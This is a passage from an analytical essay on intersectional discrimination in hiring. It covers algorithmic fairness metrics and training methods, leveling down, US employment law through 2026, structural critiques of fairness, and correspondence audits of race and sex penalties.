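| Subgroup fairness | 0.01 for all four groups | 0.006 for Black women, 0.008 for men | Severe harm to a small group |
| Multicalibration | Depends on the scores and on later performance | Depends on the scores and on later performance | Unequal hiring based on accurate scores, and errors in the recorded results |
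| Differential fairness | Infinite without imaginary applicants | 1.0 | Groups with too little data |

For the two firms in this report's tables, differential fairness gives the clearest warning. If the main worry is that an algorithm underrates capable people, multicalibration is more useful, provided the employer has good performance data. The case for subgroup fairness is strongest when there are too many small groups to estimate each rate separately.

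With all three, someone still has to decide which groups to check. Gohar and Cheng warn that researchers may leave out groups because their programs can't handle them, and so repeat the gerrymandering they set out to prevent.

An audit of one algorithm can also miss disadvantages that build up over several steps. Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi (2023), in *Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning*, describe an older disabled woman who might face discrimination over her sex at one stage of hiring, her disability at the next and her age at the last. Suppose her group passes each of the three stages at 85% of the best group's rate. Every stage would satisfy the four-fifths rule, but her group's final hiring rate would be 61% of the best group's.

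### Newer ways to train fairer models

Several recent methods add a penalty for unfairness to the quantity a model minimizes in training, a technique called regularization. The developer chooses the penalty's weight, and a larger weight usually makes predictions fairer but less accurate.

Lee and colleagues base their penalty on distance covariance, which roughly measures whether people who differ more in their protected attributes also tend to get predictions that differ more. It is zero only if the predictions are independent of the attributes. It can handle age as a number, so the developer doesn't have to divide people into age bands before training.

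They tested two versions of the penalty on criminal defendants' records from the COMPAS dataset, named after a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The protected attributes were sex, ethnicity and age. The penalty reduced a measure of the differences between groups' average predictions from 0.25 to 0.09 or 0.10, depending on the version. Some differences remained, especially among the youngest and oldest people. That isn't surprising, since the training data included only five men over 65 in the "other" ethnic category.

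The method did better on 100,000 motor insurance policies, where the protected attributes were sex and region. The same measure fell from 0.081 to about 0.006, while a standard measure of prediction error rose by less than 2%. The developers used sex and region only to calculate the penalty during training, so the model made its predictions without them. This would help an insurer in the European Union, where the law forbids using sex to set prices.

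*MIFair* (2026) describes a penalty based on mutual information, which measures how much a prediction reveals about a person's group. On Adult, a dataset of US census records, the largest gaps between groups shrank toward zero as the penalty grew. All pairs of groups ended up within 0.2 of each other, which the paper describes as a commonly accepted range. That standard is lenient for hiring, since the firm in the second table would pass even though its rate for white men is 0.14 above its rate for Black women.

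A search may miss the worst group. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with mixed-integer optimization, a way to solve problems in which some of the choices are yes-or-no, such as whether to include an attribute in the definition of a group. Given enough time, the method can prove that no group in the data is worse than the one it found. The paper uses five sets of census records from California, with up to 56 million possible combinations of attributes.

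Even when it ran for only five minutes, the new search consistently found groups with notably more unfairness than those found by the program from Kearns and colleagues. The older program may therefore label an unfair model fair. The new search proved that it had found the worst group when groups were defined by combinations of attributes, but it could not do this in the time allowed when they were defined by weighted sums.

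Němeček and colleagues also use the search in training. They first fit a model without fairness constraints. Then they find a group that exceeds the limit, add a constraint for that group alone, and fit the model again, repeating these steps until they can find no group that exceeds the limit. This never took more than 47 constraints, apparently because fixing a few of the worst groups also fixed most of the others. Accuracy fell modestly, and on new data the worst gap was usually less than 1.5 times the limit.

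This improves the search, but the researchers kept the weighting by group size. They usually set the limit for false positives at 0.01. If group members whose correct answer is no make up 5% of the people in the data, the group's false positive rate can still differ from the average by 20 percentage points. The method is also slow. The researchers allowed four hours to train each simple model on 10,000 people.

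### Lost accuracy and leveling down

The next table shows how much some of these methods reduce accuracy. The studies measure unfairness differently, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

| Study and data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Unfairness before | Unfairness after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kearns and colleagues, communities | 88% | 79% | 0.025 | 0 |
| Foulds and colleagues, COMPAS | 70.0% | 68.6% | 0.90 | 0.21 |
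| Foulds and colleagues, Adult | 83.9% | 81.1% | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Lee and colleagues, COMPAS | 66.3% | 63.2% or 64.6% | 0.25 | 0.09 or 0.10 |

On the COMPAS data, Foulds and colleagues brought the groups close enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule with a loss of 1.4 percentage points. When they trained a model for subgroup fairness on the same data, with the limit set to zero, ε fell only to 0.83, which supports their complaint about the weighting.

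Their result on the Adult data is less encouraging. ε fell from 1.6 to 0.4 when measured on the model's predicted probabilities, but it was still 1.6 for the yes-or-no decisions in the table, so one group was about five times as likely as another to get some outcome. Probabilities that are fair on average can still lead to unfair decisions once someone applies a cutoff.

Foulds and colleagues respond to the loss of accuracy by pointing out that researchers measure accuracy against historical data, which may itself be unfair. If biased managers wrote the performance reviews, a model whose predictions match those reviews less often may lead to better decisions. This argument is much weaker when the outcome is something like cancer, which doctors can confirm with a biopsy.

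A more serious objection is that a developer can achieve equality by making some groups worse off without helping anyone. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this "levelling down" in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, and cancer screening is one of their examples. Suppose a program detects 90% of cancers in white women and 70% in Black women. Raising Black women's rate may require better scans or more data. Lowering white women's rate to 70% would also satisfy a rule of equal detection, and it requires only a change of threshold. Even an algorithm that gives everyone a negative result satisfies subgroup fairness. The training methods avoid that extreme only because they also aim for accuracy.

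The objection is weaker when an employer has a fixed number of jobs, because a job that one group loses goes to somebody else. It is stronger for error rates and for algorithms that can recommend any number of people. In the crime experiment, for example, total error rose as unfairness fell, but the totals don't show whether the communities that had too many false positives got fewer.

One possible defense of leveling down is that equality has value in itself, even when nobody gains materially. For example, a visibly worse service for one group may mark its members as inferior. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider such arguments but conclude that developers rarely do the analysis needed to justify it in a particular case. That seems right for cancer screening, where missing more cancers for the sake of equal rates would be very hard to defend.

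Their alternative is to level up by setting a minimum rate for every group. Suppose the 205 people selected in the second hiring table got interviews rather than jobs. With a minimum of 16%, the firm would have to invite four more Black women, without withdrawing any other invitation. But a minimum doesn't limit how far ahead the other groups can be. The firm could still invite 40% of white men, and if the interviews led to a fixed number of jobs, this would reduce Black women's chances of getting one. For a screening tool used in hiring, it would make sense to combine a minimum rate with a limit on the ratio between groups.

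## The case for judging individuals without group categories

Subgroup audits and hiring targets both require sorting applicants by race and sex, and some judges and scholars object to that sorting. They believe each applicant has a right not to lose a job because of her race or sex, but no group has a right to a share of the jobs. On this view, an employer that rejects an applicant because she is a Black woman has wronged her, no matter how Black women have fared as a group.

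Justice Antonin Scalia defended this principle in *Adarand Constructors v. Peña* (1995), a case about preferences in federal contracting. He wrote that no race can be a creditor or a debtor under the Constitution, and that even well-meant racial entitlements preserve the way of thinking that produced slavery. Law professor David Bernstein argues in *Classified* (2022) that federal officials settled on the main American racial categories in the 1970s, largely for record-keeping, and that the categories then shaped how people saw themselves. The Office of Legal Counsel calls "Asian" and "Hispanic" overbroad and arbitrary. "Black women" has some of the same weakness, since it covers both a recent immigrant from Nigeria and a woman whose family has lived in Mississippi for two centuries.

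It is hard to test whether official categories deepen divisions or just record them. But doing without them is not enough to end discrimination. In 2019, Quillian and colleagues compared hiring experiments from nine countries and found that France, which tightly restricts the collection of racial statistics, had one of the highest levels of discrimination against nonwhite applicants.

Another argument is that each new category creates claims against other people. The sociologist Nathan Glazer warned in *Affirmative Discrimination* (1975) that groups left out of preferences would demand their own. In the first hiring table, ten white women and ten Black men would lose their jobs if the firm hired at equal rates, and they might object. They would have a grievance if they had won their jobs fairly, but not if they got them only because the firm was excluding Black women.

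### Changing one thing at a time

Individualists can solve part of the hiring problem without a new protected class. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that Title VII uses a "but-for" test of causation, in which courts "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An event can have several but-for causes. If one driver runs a red light and another fails to signal a turn, each error may be a but-for cause of the collision.

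Suppose a Black woman would get a job if the employer ignored race and sex. The table shows what would happen to her under four discriminatory rules.

| Employer's rule | If she were a Black man | If she were a white woman | If she were a white man |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No Black women | Hired | Hired | Hired |
| No women | Hired | Rejected | Hired |
| No Black people | Rejected | Hired | Hired |
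| Only white men | Rejected | Rejected | Hired |

Under the first rule, she would have the job if she were a man, and also if she were white. She can therefore win a sex claim or a race claim without the combined claim that the Fifth Circuit recognized in *Jefferies*.

An employer that rejects Black women can't defend itself by pointing to the white women and Black men it hired. In *Bostock*, Justice Neil Gorsuch imagined an employer that fires Hannah for being too masculine and Bob for being too feminine. That employer has discriminated twice, even though it treats men and women about equally as groups. Gorsuch also imagined an application form with a single box for anyone who is "either black or Catholic". An employer that rejects everyone who ticks it discriminates even if it never learns whether a particular applicant is Black or Catholic. The Court did not discuss Black women, but the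 same reasoning would cover a box for them.

The last row of the table, an employer that hires only white men, is a problem for this approach. That employer would still reject a Black woman if she were a Black man or a white woman, so changing one attribute at a time never changes the outcome. Taken literally, the test would clear the most broadly prejudiced employer. A court would probably avoid that result, and since 1991 a worker has been able to establish a violation by showing that race or sex was a "motivating factor". But the employer can still escape damages by proving that it would have made the same decision without that factor. The simplest solution is to change race and sex together, as a combined claim does.

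The test also requires evidence of how the firm would have treated a Black woman if she had been a different race or sex. The first firm hired 26.7% of Black men and 23.3% of white women who applied. Had it hired the 50 Black women at the Black men's rate, about 13 would have got jobs, and at the white women's rate, about 12. Most would still have been rejected, and it would be hard to tell which ones. Although the right belongs to an individual, much of the evidence for it comes from groups, because a plaintiff has to compare herself with the people the firm hired unless a manager has said something revealing.

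### Why the test fails for neutral rules

The but-for test does not work for disparate impact. In the earlier example, a firm requires five years' experience in a trade that had excluded Black women. A Black woman with one year of experience would still be rejected if she were a man or a white woman with the same résumé. The rule's effect on Black women appears only in a comparison of how often each group meets the requirement. If the rule admits equal shares of men and women, and of Black and white applicants, only a comparison that treats Black women as a group will reveal the effect.

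Many individualists accept this consequence because they already distrust disparate impact. The law professor Gail Heriot argues that almost every job requirement disadvantages some protected group, so the doctrine makes almost all of them presumptively illegal. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the doctrine pushes employers into race-based decisions, relying mainly on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In that case, New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam on which white candidates had done better than others, because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled that this was discrimination because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

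*Ricci* is good evidence that the pressure exists. But the Office of Legal Counsel's solution would leave little of disparate impact liability. An employer would only have to show that a requirement is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. To win, the worker would then have to identify an alternative that works equally well and costs no more. Under that test, the firm with the experience rule would almost certainly prevail.

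The opinion lists aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements as presumptively job-related, although the Supreme Court struck down both kinds of requirement in *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair reading of the facts, but the Court accepted a finding that the company had no discriminatory intent and still ruled against it.

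### What happens when employers can't see names

If race and sex should not affect a decision, an obvious policy is to hide them. The results of doing so have been mixed.

In *Do Anonymous Job Application Procedures Level the Playing Field?*, Åslund and Skans (2012) studied parts of the city administration in Gothenburg, Sweden, that removed identifying details from job applications. Women and people of non-Western origin became more likely to get interviews. Women also received more job offers, but people of non-Western origin did not. The city had not assigned the procedure at random, so the researchers compared offices that used it with offices that did not.

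In a randomized experiment in France, anonymous résumés reduced minority candidates' chances of getting an interview. In *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015), Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon studied firms that agreed to receive either ordinary or anonymous résumés from the public employment service. They defined minority candidates as immigrants, children of immigrants and residents of deprived neighborhoods. With ordinary résumés, about 1 in 10 minority candidates got an interview, compared with 1 in 8 others. With anonymous résumés, the figures were 1 in 22 and 1 in 6. The impact ratio, which is the minority interview rate divided by the rate for others, therefore fell from about 0.8 to 0.27.

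The researchers suggest two reasons. The firms that volunteered probably already treated minority candidates relatively well. And when recruiters knew who a candidate was, they may have made allowances for weaknesses such as a gap in employment, which they could not do for an anonymous candidate.

An Australian government trial, *Going Blind to See More Clearly* (2017), supports the same conclusion. More than 2,100 public servants chose a shortlist from invented candidates. When they could see the candidates' names and other identifying details, they were 8.6% more likely to shortlist minority women and 5.8% more likely to shortlist minority men. People may be more generous to invented candidates than to real ones, but this is one of the few such experiments to report results for minority women separately.

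An individualist could call the Australian result a success, since anonymity removed a preference. The French result is harder to dismiss, because if a gap in a résumé reflects a lack of opportunity rather than ability, a recruiter who knows the candidate's background may judge her more accurately as an individual.

If the first firm's managers reject Black women when they read résumés, hiding names would help only until the interview, when the managers meet the applicants. It would not help if the cause is a rule about experience.

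### How a blind model can infer race and sex

An algorithm may respond to race and sex even when both are hidden at every stage of its decision, because it can use proxies, which are other facts correlated with them. Lee and colleagues give the example of redlining, in which location stands in for ethnicity.

A model can combine several weak proxies into a strong one. Black women are 5% of the pool of 1,000 applicants. Suppose that a certain neighborhood, a certain college and a certain former employer are each four times as common on Black women's résumés as on other people's, and are otherwise unrelated. An applicant with one of these clues has a 17% chance of being a Black woman. With two the chance is 46%, and with all three it is 77%. If past managers avoided hiring Black women, a model trained to imitate their decisions will mark down résumés with these clues, even though it is never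 given anyone's race or sex.

Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting program trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The program marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

Proxies also make the but-for test ambiguous. To determine whether Amazon's program would have scored an applicant higher if she had been a man, a court would have to decide whether the imagined man was also captain of the women's chess club. A disparate-treatment claim also requires intent, and a company that never gave its model data on race or sex can plausibly say it had none. Disparate impact is the more natural claim against such a model, so limits on such claims matter especially for automated hiring.

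Developers can remove some proxies, but they need to know applicants' race and sex to find out which facts act as proxies and whether removing them worked. A company can hide this information from the model and still give it to an auditor, but only if the company collects the data in the first place.

### How US law had changed by late 2026

Recent changes in US law have moved it toward the individualist view, but they affect a Black woman's combined claim in different ways.

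In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It let applicants write about how race had affected their lives, as long as colleges assess them as individuals. The ruling does not weaken the claim of a Black woman who says that an employer rejected her for her race and sex, since she is also objecting to the use of race. But it increases the legal risk for programs meant to help Black women. In 2024, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked a venture fund's grant contest for businesses owned by Black women, holding that the contest probably violated section 1981, the law the GM workers had also used.

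In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a straight woman said she had lost a promotion and then her job to gay colleagues. Some appeals courts had required extra evidence from majority-group plaintiffs. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement because Title VII gives every individual the same protection. The ruling weakens Judge Wangelin's "greater standing" objection, since everyone can now sue on the same terms. It doesn't make Black women's claims easier to prove, because they never faced the extra requirement.

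The changes to disparate impact weaken her position more. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to make disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that the EEOC would close its pending disparate-impact charges. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion followed in June 2026. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also given up such cases, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) describes a similar change for schools, but neither of these two changes affects job claims under Title VII.

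The statute has not changed. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not end private suits or claims under state law. A Black woman can still challenge the five-year experience rule, but she will probably have to pay for statistics and lawyers herself. The risk is that courts will adopt the opinion's reasoning. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination, and the Office of Legal Counsel wants to read Title VII similarly.

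In June 2026, the EEOC also voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action (EEOC, 2026). That makes intersectional targets riskier for employers, although the Supreme Court decisions allowing some voluntary plans still stand (J. J. Keller, *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans*, 2026). In October, the EEOC rescinded its guidance on arrest and conviction records. A Black woman can still challenge an employer's use of such records, but an ordinary race claim may serve her better than one combining race and sex, because Black men have records much more often than Black women do. The agency has also sent its plan to rescind the 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

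The proposal that bears most directly on combined claims of race and sex discrimination would end the EEO-1, an annual report that private employers with 100 or more workers must file. The report counts men and women of each race in each job category, so it shows how many Black women a company employs and at what level. On July 21, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending this and similar reports, which it called "potentially unconstitutional", according to Bricker's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements*. The vote did not itself end the reports, and the EEOC (2026) took comments until August 24. A separate proposal on the agency's agenda would drop the duty to keep records that allow analysis of hiring procedures by race and sex, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

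Commissioner Kotagal defended the reports partly because disparate-impact analysis needs them. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Chair Andrea Lucas answered by citing the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion. That opinion still allows plaintiffs to use statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination. A Black woman suing the first firm would need to show that it had hired none of the 50 Black women who applied, which she could do only if someone had counted them.

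## The case that better categories leave the causes in place

Some scholars argue that counting Black women separately, and even raising their hiring rate to everyone else's, would not change whatever had kept them out. In their view, intersectionality was never mainly about finer categories.

Crenshaw gives them some support. Alongside her legal argument for combined claims, she wrote that adding Black women to "an already established analytical structure" would not end their exclusion. She was writing about feminist theory and antiracist politics, not hiring rates, but she made a similar complaint about employment law. She imagined a basement where disadvantaged people stand on each other's shoulders, with those who have several disadvantages at the bottom and those who have only one at the top, touching the ceiling. The people upstairs open a hatch, but mostly for those who can say that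 only one disadvantage keeps them in the basement. An intersectional target would let some Black women through the hatch but leave the ceiling in place.

Crenshaw wanted workers who face discrimination to challenge the whole employment system together, from the bottom up. She thought courts discouraged this when they refused to let a Black woman represent all women or all Black workers, because workers with only one disadvantage then do better by protecting the advantages they have.

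### What equal hiring rates can hide

Suppose the firm with 1,000 applicants now hires exactly 20% of each group, including 10 of the 50 Black women. Every impact ratio is 1, and the firm's scores for subgroup fairness and differential fairness are both zero. But it still finds applicants through staff referrals, gives points for years in a trade that long excluded Black women, and lays off its newest workers first.

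The referral scheme affects who applies. If Black women are 10% of qualified workers in the area but only 5% of 1,000 applicants, because few of the staff know any, then a 20% hiring rate gives them 10 jobs instead of the 20 they would get if they applied in proportion to their numbers. The selection rate doesn't measure this loss because it counts only people who applied.

The points for experience affect which Black women get the jobs. If the firm equalizes its rates by taking the top fifth of each group, it will still choose the ten Black women with the most years in the trade and pass over others who learned the same skills elsewhere. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. Both get a loan, but the model counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in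 favor of the other. A hiring model could likewise penalize career gaps only in Black women and still accept a fifth of every group.

If the firm had 800 workers before it hired these 200, and a recession then forces it to cut 200 jobs, the seniority rule can undo all of the hiring.

| Group | Staff before | New hires | Staff after | Share laid off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 640 | 100 | 740 | 14% |
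| White women | 80 | 60 | 140 | 43% |
| Black men | 75 | 30 | 105 | 29% |
| Black women | 5 | 10 | 15 | 67% |

The firm loses everyone it just hired and is left with its original staff. Much the same happened to the Black women at General Motors.

A critic of this firm would have it change the practices themselves. The firm could advertise jobs openly and replace the points for experience with a trial of the work. It could also backdate the seniority of women it had once turned away, as the court did for the Black women in *Payne*. But if the firm still has to cut 200 jobs, someone else will lose a job for each woman this protects.

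The table also shows why Crenshaw's coalition would be hard to build. The newest white women, Black men and Black women all have reason to oppose the seniority rule, and so do the 100 newest white men. But the 80 white women and 75 Black men who were hired first keep their jobs because of it.

### Weak and strong fairness

Developers usually try to make an algorithm fair by finding a gap between groups in its results and removing it. In *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, the philosopher Youjin Kong (2022) calls this fairness in a weak sense. Fairness in the strong sense would mean using algorithms to challenge oppression and make society fairer.

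Kong imagines a company that trains a hiring algorithm on 25 years of applications and defines success as staying at least four years and getting at least one promotion. The company hardly ever promoted Asian women, and many of them left. Most of the employees who succeeded by this definition were white men, so the algorithm learns to prefer them. Equal hiring rates would bring more Asian women into a company that still doesn't promote them, so strong fairness would start with the promotions.

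Her other example is a graduate program in philosophy. Black people earned 1.1% of US doctorates in the field, compared with 8.8% across all fields, according to a 2018 survey. If 30 white men and 3 Black women apply and the program admits a third of each, it takes 10 white men and 1 Black woman. Kong thinks it may need to admit two or all three of the Black women to counteract a culture that discourages them from applying. This is an odd remedy for her to choose, because it still works by adjusting rates. One or two more students might eventually help change the culture, but the program would also have to look at what it teaches and who mentors its students, both of which she mentions as causes.

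Kong also objects that any list of groups is a political choice. Airport body scanners, for example, require the operator to select "male" or "female". An auditor who compares false alarms across the recorded groups will miss the problem this causes for nonbinary travelers, because the system has no category for them. For this reason, Gohar and Cheng want people from outside computer science to help choose the groups.

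Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, argues that data researchers have inherited three bad habits from US discrimination law. They look for a culprit, though now it is often a bad dataset or algorithm instead of a bad manager. They study disadvantage without asking what produces the matching advantage. And they concentrate on how a system distributes rights, opportunities and money, leaving out matters such as dignity and who sets the standards.

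All three habits would mislead an auditor at the firm above. The seniority rule disadvantages Black women without any error or prejudiced manager. An auditor who asks why Black women lack experience may not ask why the firm values experience so highly, even though the points mainly help white men. Equal hiring rates don't give Black women any say in what counts as good work. Hoffmann adds that even equal error rates can be unfair in practice, since a richer person has more time and money to contest a wrong decision.

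Hoffmann calls the search through many subgroups an improvement, but says it still takes the categories as given. She also argues that for the people at the bottom, the focus on rights and resources "has not worked", citing mass incarceration and growing racial wealth gaps. That is weak evidence, because those gaps might have been larger without civil rights law. She does accept that rights and resources may be part of the solution.

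### How computer scientists use the concept

Two reviews support the claim that most technical work uses intersectionality narrowly. In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) examined 30 papers on AI fairness. They took six themes from the sociologists Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge, wrote three or four questions about each, and counted a theme as present if a paper answered at least one of its questions. By this generous standard, 97% of the papers dealt with complexity, which often just meant considering many groups, but only 53% dealt with power. One paper handled intersectional fairness by joining the ethnicity and marital status columns into a variable called "EthnicMarital".

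Of the papers that cited the literature on intersectionality, 64% discussed power, compared with 25% of those that didn't, but only eight papers were in the second group. The review also can't show that discussing power leads to better systems, because a paper could discuss it at length and propose nothing useful.

Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, found 268 papers that mentioned intersectionality at two conferences on AI and society. Only 63 fit the broader meaning, even though they kept any paper they disagreed about. Drawing on those 63, they recommend that AI developers work with other disciplines, write down how their own backgrounds may affect their choices, and pay affected communities and share control with them. They also recommend that developers examine who benefits from a system and ask whether it should be built at all.

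### Can a model separate the causes?

To change causes, an employer has to know which ones matter. Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2020), in *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking*, try to separate the routes by which race and sex affect an applicant's score. The effect can be direct, as when a manager marks Black women down, or it can pass through an intermediate factor, such as experience. Their model also allows for an interaction between race and sex.

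Someone then has to decide whether the factor in between is a legitimate reason for a gap. Suppose white men average 8 years of experience in the trade. Being a woman lowers the average by one year, being Black lowers it by one, and being both lowers it by three more, so Black women average 3 years. Each year earns two points. A white man with 7 years is one year below his group's average, and a Black woman with 4 years is one year above hers.

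If experience is a legitimate reason, the man wins 14 points to 8. If the employer decides the gap comes from exclusion, the method scores everyone as if they had been Black women. The man stays one year below average, but the average is now 3, so he gets credit for 2 years and loses 4 to 8.

A cause of a gap may count as legitimate for sex but not for race. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) discusses a moving company that tests how much applicants can lift. The company might treat the test as a legitimate reason for a gap between men and women, but not for one between Black and white applicants. In the simulated data that Yang and colleagues use, women's qualification scores are 0.92 points lower than men's, and 0.80 of that comes through the test. If the company treated the test as legitimate for sex, it would therefore correct only the other 0.12 points.

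The method works only if the assumed causes are right and no important factor is missing, such as an unrecorded one that affects both experience and scores. It also changes applicants' rankings but not the practice that produced the gap. A structural critic would find it more useful for finding the practice that matters most than for adjusting rankings.

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) make a deeper objection, to the assumption that an analyst can change one link in a causal model and leave the others alone. They discuss a well-known case from the 1970s, in which Berkeley admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied to its graduate programs. The gap arose because women more often applied to departments with many applicants per place, and it disappeared within departments. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose work underlies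 these models, relies on the assumption to separate a direct effect of sex on admission from an indirect effect through choice of department.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that this model treats sex as a physical trait, like shoe size, that causes other things. They think many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what it means socially to be a woman. On this view, the expectations that steer women toward certain subjects help make up the category. Without them, only a bodily feature would be left, and that alone doesn't explain why sex discrimination is a special wrong. The objection seems even more serious for Black women, because the model has to vary race while keeping sex fixed, as if being a woman meant the same thing for both races.

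Pearl answers that people can reason about a cause even if nobody can change it in practice. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) also reports the view that experimenters can vary perceived race, even if they can't vary race itself. That is a good defense of experiments on how managers react to a name on a résumé, although Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think most researchers misinterpret those too. It helps less with experience, because asking how many years a Black woman would have worked in the trade as a white man means imagining a different life. But the firm can drop the points for experience without answering that question. It is enough to know that the trade excluded Black women and that years spent in it do little to predict who does the job well.

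### What would count as success?

Defenders of measurement reply that an employer or a regulator can't act on an instruction to challenge oppression. Kong offers questions to guide researchers, not a single method, and Hoffmann says there is no easy fix. Neither says what result would show that a reform had worked. The people they address may also have little power to carry one out. A data scientist, for example, can't rewrite a union's seniority agreement. Vethman and colleagues discussed their recommendations with 27 people who had worked on AI projects, and participants expected their workplaces to limit how far AI experts could question a project's goals.

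Counting by race and sex together can also start a structural reform by showing that something is wrong. Vethman and colleagues credit a 2018 audit of face-analysis software with doing this, though the researchers who ran it warned against using such measurements to certify a system as free of bias. The critics mostly agree. Kong calls equal rates across combined groups a step forward, and Ovalle and colleagues say they do not reject subgroup fairness outright.

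The firm with equal hiring rates shows how the two sides could work together, since counting Black women at other stages, such as application and layoff, would reveal much of what the hiring rates miss. If open advertising works, Black women's share of applicants should rise from 5% toward 10%. If a new layoff rule works, they should no longer lose two thirds of their jobs in a recession. A reform that changes neither figure has probably failed, even if it fits the theory well.

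In *The Injustice of Fairness*, Davis and Williams (2026) argue that efforts to make algorithms fair keep failing. They would give up the goal of fairness altogether and pursue repair and redress instead. But repair also depends on records. A firm can't backdate a woman's seniority unless it knows when it turned her away.

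## Do Black women face a distinct penalty from human employers?

If race and sex interact, separate remedies can give Black women too little or too much. The firm in the earlier example hires 10% of white men and 8% each of white women and Black men. To correct this, it could add two points to the hiring rate for Black people and two points to the rate for women, which would give Black women four points. If it had hired 3% of Black women, their rate would rise to only 7%, while every other group's would be 10%. If it had hired 8% of them, their rate would rise to 12%.

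Experiments on real employers show that Black women face a race penalty. The evidence that they face an additional penalty is mixed, and whether they do seems to depend on the job.

### How an experiment can detect an interaction

In a correspondence audit, researchers send invented applications to real job advertisements, randomly assigning each application a name that signals race and sex. They then count callbacks, or replies asking for an interview or more information. Because the names are assigned at random, applicants of each race and sex have the same qualifications on average, so a consistent difference in callbacks must come from how employers react to the name.

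To measure the interaction, researchers take the gap between Black and white women and subtract the gap between Black and white men. In the example where the firm hires 3% of Black women, the race gap is −5 points among women and −2 among men, so the interaction is −3. A negative interaction means Black women do worse than the separate penalties predict, and a positive one means they do better.

Detecting a distinct penalty takes a much larger experiment than detecting a race gap. The race gap is the difference in callback rates between two halves of the applications. A distinct penalty is an interaction, the difference between the race gap among women and the race gap among men. Each of those gaps is based on only half of the applications, so chance variation in the interaction is twice as large. Researchers therefore need four times as many applications to detect an interaction the same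 size as the race gap, and 16 times as many to detect one half that size. If employers call back about 10% of applicants, an audit needs roughly 3,100 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting a race gap of three points. It needs 12,500 to detect an interaction of three points and 50,000, far more than most audits include, to detect one of 1.5 points.

### What the main audits found

The best-known audit is too small to show whether Black women face a distinct penalty. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) sent 4,870 résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. Résumés with white-sounding names got callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%. The race gap was about three points for both men and women, which looks like no interaction between race and sex.

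But the researchers used male names almost only for sales jobs, while nearly three quarters of the applications with female names were for administrative jobs. For women in sales, the race gap was only 1.5 points, half the gap for men. That would mean Black women did better than predicted, but the margin of error on the difference between the two gaps is more than four points in either direction.

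In the largest US audit, published in 2022, Berkeley economists sent about 84,000 applications for 11,000 entry-level jobs at 108 big employers between 2019 and 2021. Each pair of applications had one white-sounding and one Black-sounding name. The table gives the results of both audits. The four rates for the larger one are calculated from its published estimates.

| Audit | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Interaction (points) |
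| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boston and Chicago, all jobs | 8.9% | 9.9% | 5.8% | 6.6% | −0.2 |
| Boston and Chicago, women in sales only | 8.9% | 8.4% | 5.8% | 6.8% | +1.5 |
| 108 large employers | 24.7% | 25.5% | 23.3% | 22.7% | −1.4 |

At the large employers, a female name slightly helped white applicants and slightly hurt Black ones. This interaction between race and gender is statistically significant by itself, with a plausible range of about −0.3 to −2.5 points. But the economists also tested how race interacts with seven other characteristics, including age and college degrees, and the eight interactions together were not quite significant at the usual 5% level. This is moderately good evidence of a small, distinct penalty for Black women.

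A sex rule would not detect this penalty, because men and women had almost identical contact rates overall. A race rule would detect most of it. If these employers raised every Black applicant's chances by two percentage points, Black women would reach about 24.7%, the same as white men, and white women and Black men would both be at about 25.4%. This would close roughly five sixths of the gap between Black women and the average white applicant. The remaining pattern is a weaker version of the one in the first hiring table, where both races and both sexes have equal rates but Black women are behind.

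Averages can hide larger problems at particular companies. The same audit found that some employers favored men and others favored women, and that these preferences canceled out. Interactions between race and sex could cancel out in the same way.

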